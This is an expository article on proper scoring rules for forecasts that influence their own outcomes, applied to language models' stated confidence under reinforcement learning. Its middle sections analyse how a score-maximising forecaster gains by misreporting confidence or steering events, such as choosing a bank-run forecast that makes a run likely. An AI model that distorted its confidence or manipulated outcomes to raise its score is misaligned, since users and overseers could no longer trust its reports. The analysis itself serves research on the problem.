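# Strict propriety when a language model's stated confidence influences the outcomes or beliefs it describes

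## What a strictly proper score promises, and the assumption behind it

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can state how likely its answer is to be right, such as 95 per cent. This stated confidence is a probability forecast, like a weather forecaster's chance of rain, but about the model's own correctness. Once someone has checked the answer, developers can grade the forecast, usually with a strictly proper scoring rule. These rules grew out of meteorology in the 1950s. Under such a rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability. This guarantee assumes that the report does not affect the thing it describes. Stated confidence can violate that assumption, and then the best-scoring number may differ from the accurate one.

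### Scoring a single forecast

Meteorologists had argued for half a century about how to grade forecasts when Brier (1950) proposed a scheme in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He worried that forecasters, who often find it easier to work out how different forecasts would score than to work out the weather, might put down something they did not believe. Brier called this "playing the system" and wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to do it.

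His answer was to ask for probabilities and grade them by squared error. Let p be the reported probability of rain, and let y be 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. The Brier loss is (p − y)². A report of 0.7 has a loss of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it does not. A scoring rule is any function that gives a report a score once the outcome is known. Higher scores are better here, so the Brier score is minus the Brier loss. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) warn in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that both signs are in use, and they prefer the convention that lower scores are better.

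Now suppose that rain has true probability q. With probability q the forecaster loses (1 − p)², and otherwise p², so the expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The report p appears only in the squared gap, which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. Misreporting by 0.1 in either direction therefore raises the expected loss by 0.01. The remaining term, q(1 − q), is the expected loss that even an honest forecaster incurs because the event is uncertain. It is 0.25 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain event.

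A scoring rule is strictly proper if its expected score is highest only when the report equals the true probability. A rule that gives every report the same score is proper but not strictly proper, because it gives forecasters no reason either to lie or to be honest.

Some scoring rules look sensible but are not strictly proper. One example is the absolute difference between p and y, used in place of the squared difference. The expected loss is then q + p(1 − 2q), which is linear in p, so a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 30 per cent minimises it by reporting zero, and one who believes it is 70 per cent does so by reporting 100 per cent.

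In Brier's own example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. A forecaster who can't tell one day from another and must give the same probability each time does best with 0.3. Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores of 0.42 for a constant 0.3 and 0.44 for a constant 0.2 are double the Brier loss. Halved, they are 0.21 and 0.22, and the difference of 0.01 is the square of the 0.1 gap between the two forecasts. The actual forecasts, which varied from day to day, scored 0.19 on his scale because the forecasters had some skill in telling wet days from dry ones.

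The other standard rule is the logarithmic score, or log score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Its expected value is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and setting the slope to zero again gives p = q. It differs from the Brier score mainly at the extremes. Someone who gives zero probability to an event that occurs gets a Brier loss of 1, the largest possible, but a log score of minus infinity. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the log score is the negative of the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train language models. So a model that has learnt to predict text has had most of its training under a strictly proper rule, though the rule was applied to its predictions of the next piece of text and not to whether its answers were right.

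### Calibration is a weaker property

A score applies to a single report, whereas calibration is a property of many reports. For example, of all the answers to which a model gives 80 per cent confidence, 80 per cent should be correct. Brier also made this comparison for 85 rain forecasts, and found that it rained about half the time when forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80 per cent or higher.

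Evaluators commonly summarize a language model's calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Suppose a model states 90 per cent confidence on 60 questions and gets 45 right (75 per cent), then states 60 per cent confidence on another 40 and gets 24 right (60 per cent). Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.09. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports ECEs between 0.16 and 0.27 for the confidence its models stated in words.

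A model that gives its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question will have a low ECE, but its confidence won't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones, as *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) notes. Suppose two models are each right half the time. One always states 50 per cent confidence. The other states 90 per cent on half the questions and 10 per cent on the rest, and is right exactly that often in each group. Both have an ECE of zero, but their Brier losses are 0.25 and 0.09. Evaluations therefore usually report both ECE and Brier loss.

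### McCarthy's assumption

Waghmare and Ziegel credit the first clear statement of propriety to the computer scientist John McCarthy, in a short 1956 paper on the value of information. McCarthy (1981) later described the set-up in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik. A client hears a weatherman's probabilities, takes an action whose payoff depends on the weather, and pays the weatherman according to those probabilities and the weather that followed. The payment rule must lead the weatherman to report his actual subjective probabilities. McCarthy also wanted him to run the same costly experiments the client would have run in his place. The solution amounts to selling the weatherman the client's business and adding a fair side bet on the weather.

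One of the explicit assumptions in the 1956 paper is that neither the forecaster nor the client "can influence the predicted event", as quoted in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025). Most later work on scoring rules makes the same assumption, usually without mentioning it. The algebra above also made this assumption, because it held q fixed while p varied.

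McCarthy assumed only that the forecast does not affect the event it describes. The client still acts on the forecast, which is the reason for buying it. A farmer who hears "80 per cent" covers the hay, and that affects the hay and the farmer's income, but not the rain. The assumption is very safe for weather, but much less safe for a bank's solvency, an election or a traffic jam.

### When the forecast moves its own target

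Traffic is the everyday case. A warning of heavy traffic may cause drivers to change routes, as Boeken and colleagues observe, and so make the traffic lighter. Imagine a radio station that announces each morning the probability p of a jam on a certain bridge. If it announces zero, everyone takes the bridge and the chance of a jam is 0.9. Each increase in the announced figure puts some drivers off, so that the chance after the announcement is

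f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p.

The response map f gives the probability of the outcome once p has been reported. A performative report is one that shifts the outcome's probability. The station cannot look up the true probability and then announce it, because the probability depends on the announcement. The chance of a jam would be 0.9 if everyone ignored the radio, but announcing 0.9 lowers it to 0.45. If the station announces 0.6, the chance becomes 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. A report that is accurate once made, so that f(p) = p, is a fixed point.

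The bridge example has exactly one fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues use standard theorems to give general conditions for when fixed points exist and when there is only one. A continuous response map always has at least one. It has only one if a change in the report always moves the probability by less than some fixed fraction of that change. Otherwise there can be several. In their example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. There are three fixed points, because reports of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would each turn out accurate.

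If the response jumps, there may be no fixed point. Boeken and colleagues imagine policymakers who impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half. In this simplified version, many cases follow without distancing and few with it. No forecast is then correct, because policymakers prevent the outbreak if the forecast is above one half and let it happen otherwise.

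The symbol f can stand for either the real probability after the report or what the forecaster believes that probability to be. Oesterheld and colleagues mostly mean the belief, and assume that the forecaster knows f while the person asking for the forecast does not. The ambiguity matters for language models because the two meanings nearly coincide for a very capable forecaster but can differ for a current model.

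### How a language model states its confidence

Researchers get a stated confidence by asking for one, either in a separate prompt or in a fixed slot of the response. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the confidence can naturally go before the reasoning or after the answer. Finlay and colleagues have their models write a confidence, then the reasoning, then the answer, then a second confidence, each between its own labels.

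Pre-answer confidence estimates how often the model would solve the problem if it tried many times, since no particular answer exists yet. Post-answer confidence estimates the probability that the model's actual answer is right, given the reasoning that led to it. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared the two in GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models on factual, logical and mathematical questions. With the extra information, post-answer confidence was better calibrated in nearly all settings, though the gains were generally modest and were largest in mathematics.

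For an answer already written, the "true probability" q can be read as the probability that the answer is correct given the information and computing power the model has. The answer is already either right or wrong, so in one sense its probability of being correct is 0 or 1, but Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a predictor limited in these ways can still be uncertain about a settled fact. This difficulty does not arise when the model states its confidence before answering, because q is then the frequency of correct answers among the responses it might produce.

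Whether the stated confidence can influence anything also depends on how the model is asked for it. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) first asks for a confidence, then asks the original question again without mentioning confidence, and finally shows the model its answer and asks for a second estimate. If the first number is left out of the new prompt, it cannot affect the answer. In the single-response format of Finlay and colleagues, the model states its pre-answer confidence before it reasons, so the number can affect the reasoning.

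### Training with a correctness reward

Developers improve a model's reasoning largely by reinforcement learning. For each problem, the model samples several complete responses, called rollouts. A program gives each rollout a reward of 1 if its answer matches a reference answer and 0 if it does not. The training procedure then makes rollouts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If three of eight rollouts are correct, the average reward is 0.375. In a simple version of the method, each correct rollout then gets a weight of +0.625 in the update and each incorrect one a weight of −0.375. This type of update, which makes sampled outputs more likely in proportion to their reward, is called a policy gradient.

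Stated confidence plays no part in that reward. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and a wrong answer costs no more than declining to answer, which according to Damani and colleagues encourages overconfident guessing. Their remedy is to have the model write a confidence after its answer and to subtract the Brier loss from the correctness reward:

reward = correct − (p − correct)²,

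where "correct" is 1 or 0 and p is the stated confidence (they write q for it). A right answer at 80 per cent confidence earns 1 − 0.04, or 0.96. A wrong one at the same confidence earns −0.64. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same sum.

### Three routes from the number back to the outcome

For a language model, f(p) is the probability that the final answer is correct after the model states confidence p. McCarthy's assumption requires f to be constant, but it may vary with p in three ways.

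One way a model's stated confidence can influence the outcome is through the model's later reasoning. The stated number stays in the text from which the model continues, so it can change the reasoning, the answer, or whether the model answers at all.

People and software also act on the stated confidence. Kale lists what a program may do in response: look up documents, call a tool, use more computation, or defer the question. Any of these can change whether the final answer is right.

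The remaining way for stated confidence to affect the outcome it describes is through training updates. A reward that depends on stated confidence changes the model, and so can change the model's chance of being right.

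## Why the best-scoring report is usually not the accurate one

If a stated probability changes the chance of the event it describes, a forecaster can improve its expected score by reporting a number closer to the true probability or one that makes the outcome easier to predict. These two aims usually conflict, so the report that maximises the expected score usually differs from the true probability. The size of the error depends on the scoring rule and how strongly the event responds to the report. Most of the theory comes from Oesterheld and colleagues, who model a forecaster that tries only to maximise its score.

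### Two ways to lower the loss

The expected Brier loss has the same form as before, with the response map f(p) in place of the fixed probability q:

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

When q was fixed, the forecaster could reduce only the squared error. Now the report influences q, so it also affects the second term, the loss due to uncertainty. Boeken and colleagues use this split to explain why forecasters gain by steering towards outcomes that are easier to predict.

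To find the best report, multiply out the loss, which gives p² − 2pf(p) + f(p), and set its slope to zero:

2p − 2f(p) − 2pf′(p) + f′(p) = 0,

which rearranges to

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − 1/2).

f′(p) is the slope of the response map. A slope of 0.2 means that raising the report by 10 percentage points raises the true probability by 2. The left side is the error, meaning the reported probability minus the true one. If the report has no influence, the slope is zero, so the error is also zero, as a strictly proper rule ordinarily guarantees. Otherwise, the error is zero only when the best-scoring report is exactly one half.

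A positive slope means that the forecast is partly self-fulfilling. The best-scoring report is then more extreme than the truth, so it is too high if it is above one half and too low if it is below. A negative slope means that the forecast is partly self-defeating, and the best-scoring report then lies between the truth and one half. The radio station's forecast of jams on the bridge is partly self-defeating. Its accurate announcement is 60 per cent, but 57.5 per cent scores best, and the true chance of a jam is then 61.25 per cent. This lowers the station's expected loss only slightly, from 0.240 to 0.239.

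### A self-fulfilling forecast of 70 per cent

Now take an event with the response map

f(p) = 0.7 + 0.2(p − 0.7).

The only accurate report is 0.7. The first-order condition becomes 0.8p − 0.56 = 0.2p − 0.1, so the report with the lowest expected loss is 0.46/0.6, or about 0.767. That report makes the true probability 0.713, so the forecaster overstates it by about 5 percentage points. The expected loss is 0.207, compared with 0.210 for the accurate report, because the squared error adds about 0.003 but the uncertainty term falls by nearly 0.006.

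A small exaggeration from 0.7 adds very little to the penalty for error. If the forecaster reports 0.71, the true probability rises to 0.702. The error is 0.008, and its square is only 0.00006, whereas the uncertainty term falls by 0.0008, more than ten times as much. Because the penalty grows with the square of the error, each further step of the same size adds more to it, and at 0.767 the penalty is rising as fast as the uncertainty term is falling.

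*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* (Treutlein, Hudson and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the same work, explains the incentive with a betting market. Maximising a proper score is equivalent to trading shares that each pay $1 if the event happens and are sold at a range of prices. A trader with no influence on the event buys every share that costs less than their probability for it, then stops. A trader whose purchases make the event more likely can gain by overpaying for one more share, because that purchase raises the value of the shares they already own.

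In the example, a report of 0.7 makes the forecaster's Brier loss 0.40 lower if the event happens than if it does not. This difference is the forecaster's stake in the event happening. After a report of 0.5, the two losses are equal, so the stake is zero and the forecaster gains nothing by making the event slightly more or less likely.

### The log score and stronger influence

Treutlein and colleagues derive a version of the condition that covers every smooth strictly proper rule. Let g(p) be the stake after a report of p: the score if the event happens minus the score if it does not. Let g′(p) be the rate at which the stake grows as p rises. This rate is also the curvature of the score, which determines how heavily the rule penalises a small error. At the best report,

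p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p).

The error is therefore large when the report has a lot of influence, when the forecaster has a large stake in the outcome, or when the rule penalises small errors lightly. For the Brier score, g(p) is 2p − 1 and g′(p) is 2, which reproduces the earlier formula. For the log score, the ratio g/g′ is p(1 − p) ln(p/(1 − p)). Its absolute value never exceeds about 0.22, while that of the Brier ratio reaches 0.5 when p is 0 or 1.

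The table compares the two scores for the event above and for another with the same accurate report of 0.7 but a slope of 0.6.

| Slope of f | Score | Best report | True probability after it | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Brier | 0.767 | 0.713 | 0.053 |
| 0.2 | Log | 0.752 | 0.710 | 0.041 |
| 0.6 | Brier | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 | Log | 0.938 | 0.843 | 0.095 |

Suppose the accurate report is 0.7 and the event's probability rises linearly with the reported probability p, with a slope of 0.6. Under the Brier score, the forecaster does best to report certainty, which raises the event's probability to 0.88. The expected loss is then 0.12, compared with 0.21 for the accurate report. The first-order condition has only one solution, p = 0.1, which is the worst possible report. If the slope is above one half, the loss is concave in p, so its minimum is always at 0 or 1. When the accurate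 report is 0.7, certainty is already the best report at a slope of 0.375.

The log score's infinite penalty rules out a report of 1 while the event might still fail to happen.

### How general the failure is

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids this problem, even when a change in the forecast produces a smaller change in the outcome's probability and only one report is accurate. For any strictly proper rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response map with a slope below 1 for which that probability is the only accurate report but another report scores better.

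The proof starts with the case where the event's probability always equals the reported probability, so that f(p) = p. Every report is then accurate, and the forecaster can pick whichever scores best. Under any strictly proper rule, the expected score of an accurate report is a strictly convex function of the report, so for any report between 0 and 1, there is a better-scoring one closer to 0 or to 1. Under the Brier score, for example, an accurate report of 1 has no loss, whereas an accurate report of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.21.

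If the report has slightly less influence on the outcome, so that a report of p produces a true probability of f(p) = 0.7 + 0.9(p − 0.7), only a report of 0.7 is accurate. Its expected loss is 0.21. A report of 1 produces a true probability of 0.97 and an expected loss of 0.03, because making the outcome more predictable lowers the loss by more than the small inaccuracy raises it.

That result establishes failure for some response maps, and a second theorem shows how common such maps are. For a map picked at random from a broad class of smooth ones, the probability is zero that the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1 and is also accurate. If such a report were accurate, the left side of the general condition would be zero, so f′(p) × g(p) would have to be zero too. That happens only by coincidence, when either the map is exactly flat at that point or the accurate report falls exactly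 where the stake is zero, which is one half for the Brier and log scores.

This finding is weaker than it may sound. The theorem assumes that the random choice spreads smoothly over possible slopes, which excludes cases where the report has no influence. In a rain forecast, for example, the map is flat everywhere and honesty remains optimal. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the error. A slope of 0.01 makes the best-scoring report inaccurate, but by at most half a percentage point under the Brier score.

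### How large the error can be

The same condition limits how large the error can be. If the slope of f is never steeper than L, up or down, the error of the best report is at most L times the largest value of g/g′. That limit is L/2 for the Brier score and about 0.22L for the log score. (Oesterheld and colleagues measure straight-line distance between lists of probabilities, which makes their figures larger by a factor of √2 when there are two outcomes.) In the example with a slope of 0.2, the limits are 0.1 and 0.045, and the actual errors are 0.053 and 0.041.

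The distance between the best report and the fixed point can be greater than the error, because the true probability changes in response to the report. If L is below 1, this distance is at most the limit on the error divided by 1 − L. In the Brier example, this bound on the distance is 0.125, and the actual distance is 0.067.

As L approaches 1, the limit on this distance becomes useless. Oesterheld and colleagues show this with a map like one that rises with a slope of 0.97 until it reaches 0.8, then stays flat. The only accurate report is 0.8, with an expected Brier loss of 0.16. A report of 0 leaves the event with a 2.4 per cent chance, so its expected loss is only 0.024. A forecaster who reports 0 is nearly right, but has made a likely event very unlikely. A small error is therefore no evidence that the forecaster hasn't affected the outcome.

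### Scoring rules built to shrink the error

The general condition also suggests reducing the error by choosing a rule whose stake g is small compared with its growth rate g′. If g(p) = e^(Kp), for example, then g′(p) = Ke^(Kp), and the ratio g/g′ is 1/K for every report. The error is then at most L/K, so setting K = L/ε keeps it within any tolerance ε. For the event with a slope of 0.2 and a tolerance of one percentage point, K is 20, the best report is 0.7125, and the true probability is 0.7025.

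The drawback is that the penalty for misreporting becomes extremely uneven. Under the exponential rule, the penalty for misreporting by a given amount is proportional to e^(Kq), where q is the true probability. With K = 20, the penalty for the same misreport is about 22,000 times as large when the true probability is 0.75 as when it is 0.25. Halving the tolerance doubles K, which squares this ratio to nearly 500 million. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that a model trained with such a rule may predict much worse near 1/2 than near 2/3. It would also make no sense to pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy in one part of the range and a few cents in another.

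A different rule with the same guarantee would not avoid this. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a rule keeps the error within ε for every map with slopes up to L, its stakes must vary exponentially as ε shrinks. The proof uses self-defeating maps that fall steeply through some probability. A forecaster who reports slightly too low makes the event more likely, and gains more from doing so when the stake is larger. The rule can deter this only if the stake grows noticeably between the lower report and the accurate one.

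Because the steep fall could be anywhere, the stake must grow by at least a fixed factor from one short interval to the next. A smaller tolerance makes the intervals shorter, so more of them fit into the range and more factors multiply together. Take L = 1 and true probabilities between 1/4 and 3/4. For a tolerance of 0.01, the theorem's formula implies that the largest penalty for a misreport of a given size must be at least 7 times the smallest. For a tolerance of 0.001, the minimum ratio is above 10²⁰.

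With three or more possible outcomes, for any given amount of influence, there is a level of error that no proper rule can get below for all response maps, however uneven its stakes. A two-outcome report is a point on a line, and the exponential rule works by making the stake grow very fast along that line. A three-outcome report is a point in a triangle. The expected score of accurate reports forms a bowl over the triangle, and accurate reports on the same contour line of the bowl score equally well.

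In the triangle, the forecaster can misreport sideways along a contour. Suppose this shifts the true probabilities uphill, to where accurate reports score better. The gain from the shift and the penalty for misreporting are both proportional to the steepness of the bowl, but the penalty also depends on how sharply the contour bends. A steeper bowl therefore raises both in the same proportion, and only sharper bends would deter misreporting. But a contour around a sizeable area cannot bend sharply along its whole length, so it always has a fairly straight stretch where misreporting raises the forecaster's score.

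This proof establishes only a small unavoidable error, roughly 0.013 times the slope when the slope is small, and the true minimum could be higher. Boeken and colleagues prove a related impossibility result for ordinary scoring rules when the forecast is conditional on the action taken in response.

### Simulated forecasters

Theorems about the worst response map do not show how inaccurate a typical best report is, so Oesterheld and colleagues computed best reports numerically. For two outcomes, they used straight-line maps with slopes from 0 to 1 and varied the position of the accurate report. For every slope up to one half, some position produced an error as large as the theory allows. At a slope of one half, this error is 25 percentage points under the Brier score and about 11 under the log score. At steeper slopes, the largest error shrinks because the map gets closer to f(p) = p, under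 which every report is accurate, and because a report cannot go below 0 or above 1.

The experiment with five outcomes used the Brier score and 1,000 random linear maps, and 948 runs finished within the two-minute time limit. The average error was 0.100 and the median 0.076, measured as straight-line distance across the five probabilities. An error of 0.1 could mean that one probability is 7 points too high and another 7 points too low. The reports were on average 0.152 away from the fixed point. Errors tended to be larger where the report had more influence (a correlation of 0.31) and where the fixed point was further from equal probabilities for all five outcomes (0.41).

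The average depends heavily on how the researchers drew their maps. The regression they report implies that the average map had a maximum slope of about 0.56, which is a lot of influence for a forecast. The simulations show that errors of 5 to 10 percentage points are common when the thing being forecast responds that strongly to the forecast and the forecaster takes full advantage of this. The simulations don't estimate the error of any actual forecaster.

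### Audits and fines

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) examines whether the threat of an audit by the people who pay for forecasts restores honesty. Let b be the probability of the event before anyone hears the forecast. In the "drift" model, the probability moves a fraction α of the way from b to the report. The example with a slope of 0.2 fits this model, with b = 0.7 and α = 0.2. In the "reversion" model, extreme forecasts push the probability back towards one half, as when a candidate's supporters hear that victory is nearly certain and stay at home. In both models, the forecaster expects a fine that grows with the distance between the report and b.

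Chan proves for both models that under any strictly proper rule, and with any size of fine, reporting b is not optimal for b strictly between 0 and 1, except possibly at one half. For drift, the Brier score and an expected fine of (k/2)(p − b)², the best report is

b + α(2b − 1)/(k + 2 − 4α),

as long as the denominator is positive and the result lies between 0 and 1. Without a fine, this gives the familiar 0.767. With k = 2, which makes the fine as heavy as the Brier penalty itself, the best report is 0.725. With k = 20 it is 0.704. Fines reduce the exaggeration but never remove it, because a squared fine is negligible for a tiny misreport and the gain from moving the outcome is not.

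Under reversion the distortion is in the opposite direction. If b is 0.9 and there is no fine, the best Brier report is 0.70, which makes the true probability 0.83. Reporting 0.9 would also be inaccurate, because it would lower the probability to 0.64. Chan compares the report with b, the probability before the forecast, and treats any difference as manipulation, while Oesterheld and colleagues compare it with the probability afterwards. The two standards coincide under drift.

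Chan's own solution is to give the same score whatever the forecaster reports, so that only the fine depends on the report. The fine is smallest at b, so in theory the forecaster does best to report b. But this assumes that the auditor can tell how far a report is from b, which is close to already having the forecast. Chan acknowledges this and adds that it is unclear how one would impose such a fine on an algorithm.

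### A single number about being right

A language model that states one confidence for its answer, as in the training scheme of Damani and colleagues, is making a two-outcome forecast. The impossibility result for three outcomes therefore does not apply, though it would if the model had to spread its probability over several candidate answers. The limits on the error still hold, so if raising the stated confidence by 10 points changes the chance of a right answer by at most 2 points, the best-scoring confidence is off by at most 10 points under the Brier score and about 4.5 under the log score.

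If the influence is self-fulfilling, the best-scoring confidence is too extreme. With a slope of 0.2 on every question, a model that maximised its Brier score would be right 82 per cent of the time when it stated 90 per cent, and 18 per cent of the time when it stated 10 per cent. This would look like ordinary overconfidence on a calibration plot. To identify the cause, evaluators would have to change the stated number and see whether accuracy changed with it. One reader of the post by Treutlein and colleagues suggested that the same mechanism might explain why people are overconfident, if confidence helps them succeed.

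The influence could also be self-defeating, for example if a model checks its work less carefully after stating high confidence. With a slope of −0.2, answers given at 90 per cent confidence would be right 98 per cent of the time, and the model would look underconfident. The theory does not determine whether the slope is positive or negative for language models, or whether it is large enough to matter. Under the Brier score, overstating by 5 points at a stated confidence of 80 per cent requires a slope of about 0.17.

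All these figures assume that the score is the model's only payoff. If another payoff also depends on the report, the best report shifts again, by an amount that also depends on the curvature of the score. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) shows this for an AI agent that needs approval to act. The figures also assume that the model accounts for its own influence when it chooses a number, but some training methods lead to a fixed point instead.

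## Which report counts as truthful when reporting changes the belief

The size of an error depends on which probability counts as the true one, and Chan uses a different one from Oesterheld and colleagues. When a report changes what the forecaster believes, the truthful report could plausibly be the belief held before speaking, the belief held after speaking, or the belief about what would happen if nobody heard the report.

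For the radio station that forecasts jams on a bridge, three different numbers could count as the truthful report. If nobody listened, the chance of a jam would be 0.9. The fixed point, the only announcement that is accurate once made, is 0.6. The belief before speaking depends on what the station expects to announce. If the producer expects the presenter to repeat yesterday's figure of 0.4, the producer puts the chance of a jam at 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

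Sincerity ordinarily means stating the belief one held before speaking, and a forecaster can do that without knowing the response map. But the number may be out of date as soon as anyone hears it, since announcing 0.7 lowers the chance of a jam to 0.55. Forecasters who can predict their own reports may also change their beliefs before they speak. A producer who knew that the announcement would be 0.7 would no longer believe 0.7, so announcing it would not be sincere. Forecasters who know exactly what they will say, and who say what they believe, must therefore be reporting a fixed point.

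The case for reporting a fixed point, a probability that is still correct after it is reported, is that listeners can rely on it. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that nobody could draw useful conclusions from a report if the probability after it could be far from the reported one. Ordinary evaluation also uses this standard, because the Brier loss and the ECE both compare stated probabilities with what happened after they were stated. But some events have no fixed point, and others have several, in which case the forecaster's choice of report determines how likely the event is.

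If a forecaster reports what would happen if nobody heard the forecast, and is scored only on that situation, it has no reason to influence anything. Oesterheld and colleagues say that a very capable forecasting system would ideally not think about its influence on the world at all, and they mention earlier proposals to ask such systems about worlds that their reports cannot affect. Such a forecast also helps a council decide whether to issue a traffic warning. But a driver who hears "90 per cent" and takes it literally will be badly wrong, because the chance is now 45 per cent. The forecast is also hard to check unless the station sometimes stays silent.

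When a language model states its confidence before answering, three numbers could count as the truthful report. The first is its belief before speaking, which is the accuracy it expects before it writes the number. The second is the fixed point, a number that matches the model's accuracy once that number is in the text. The third is its accuracy when nobody asks for a number. Evaluators can measure accuracy with and without a stated number by running the same questions both ways.

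### When an accurate report exists

Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954, Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani used fixed-point theorems from topology to prove that forecasts can influence events and still be accurate.

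For an event that either happens or doesn't, at least one report is accurate if the resulting probability f(p) is a continuous function of the report p. The difference f(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1, so it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1, and that report is accurate. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to any finite number of outcomes.

If two different reports are both accurate, moving from one to the other changes the probability by exactly as much as it changes the report, so the average slope of f between them is 1. This cannot happen if the absolute value of the slope always stays below some fixed number less than 1, so in that case there is only one fixed point. Banach's theorem generalizes this result and shows that repeatedly replacing any starting report with the probability it would produce leads to the fixed point. For the bridge,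 starting at 0.9 gives 0.45, 0.675, 0.5625 and so on, and each step halves the distance to 0.6.

A slope below 1 ensures that an event has at most one fixed point, but it isn't necessary. If a higher report always lowers the probability, the probability minus the report falls as the report rises, so it can equal zero only once, however steep the response. An event can have several fixed points only if the forecast is strongly self-fulfilling over part of the range, meaning that raising the report there raises the probability by at least as much.

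The function f may have no fixed point if it jumps, as in the Covid example of Boeken and colleagues, where f drops from 1 to 0 once the forecast exceeds one half. They propose asking for two forecasts instead, one for each decision the policymakers might take. The forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the policymakers do, because it affects the number of cases only through their decision. Boeken and colleagues prove that a causal diagram alone guarantees an accurate conditional forecast only if the condition blocks every path from the forecast to the outcome.

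### A bank with three accurate forecasts

The newspaper's forecast of a bank run has the opposite problem. Oesterheld and colleagues use the response map

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so each of these reports is accurate. Near 0.6 the slope is about 1.2, so readers overreact. A report of 0.7 makes the chance of a run 0.718, and a report of 0.5 makes it 0.476.

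All three reports are honest by the fixed-point standard, but they do not score equally well. The expected Brier loss of an accurate report is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at 0.6 and 0.09 at 0.1 or 0.9. A forecaster who chooses only among accurate reports will therefore avoid 0.6.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule has this effect. The proof uses the convexity behind their earlier theorem. Between any two points on the graph of an accurate report's expected score, the graph lies below the straight line joining them. Because 0.6 is a weighted average of 0.1 and 0.9 (three eighths of one and five eighths of the other), its expected score is lower than the same weighted average of their scores, so at least one of them must have a higher expected score than 0.6 does. With two outcomes, only the lowest or highest fixed point can score best, and with more outcomes, the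 best fixed point cannot be a weighted average of the others.

The Brier and log scores treat the two outcomes symmetrically, so 0.1 and 0.9 tie. Other strictly proper rules break the tie. Under the exponential rule from the previous section, the forecaster always scores higher if the event happens, so 0.9 is best and the bank probably fails. The newspaper could instead add a bonus of 0.01 to the Brier score whenever there is no run. The bonus does not depend on the report, so the rule remains strictly proper, but the forecaster now does better with 0.1. No bonus of this kind can make 0.6 the best of the three.

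Thus a forecaster who only reports accurate probabilities can still have a strong preference about what happens to the bank. Reporting 0.9 rather than 0.1 makes a run nine times as likely, and comparing forecasts with outcomes would not reveal that the forecaster had a choice. If inaccurate reports are also allowed, the report with the best expected Brier score is 1, which makes a run 94.6 per cent likely. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest trying to use a forecaster that reports fixed points only where there is a single fixed point and it is desirable.

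### Accuracy gained by changing the facts

Philosophers have disputed a closely related question about beliefs. According to accuracy-first epistemology, closeness to the truth makes a credence (a degree of belief) good, and philosophers often measure that closeness with the Brier loss. The view justifies rules of rational belief as means to accuracy. In 2013 Hilary Greaves challenged it with cases in which a person's credence in a proposition affects whether that proposition or others are true. Konek and Levinstein defend the view in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* and work through three of her cases.

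In *Leap*, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps him. If his credence that he will succeed is x, his chance of success is also x. Every credence therefore matches his chance, but only 0 and 1 have an expected loss of zero. In *Promotion*, Alice's insecure boss prefers unconfident employees. If her credence that she will get the promotion is x, her chance of getting it is 1 − x, so the only fixed point, where her credence equals her chance, is one half.

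The hardest case is *Imps*. Emily can clearly see a child in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out with probability 1 − 0.5x, where x is her credence that the first child is there. If x is 1, each of the ten has a 0.5 chance of coming out, and her total expected squared error is 10 × 0.25, or 2.5. If x is 0, all ten are certain to come out and she can predict them perfectly, so she is more accurate overall even though denying that the first child is there gives her an error of 1.

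Versions of decision theory differ in how they count this influence. On the evidential version, people treat adopting a credence as evidence about the outcome. On the causal version, they consider only what adopting it would cause. The deliberational version also requires that the choice still look best once they take into account that they have made it. The versions agree in all three examples, because the credence causes the outcome and the person knows how. The best credence to adopt is 0 or 1 in *Leap*, one half in *Promotion*, and 0 for the visible child in *Imps*.

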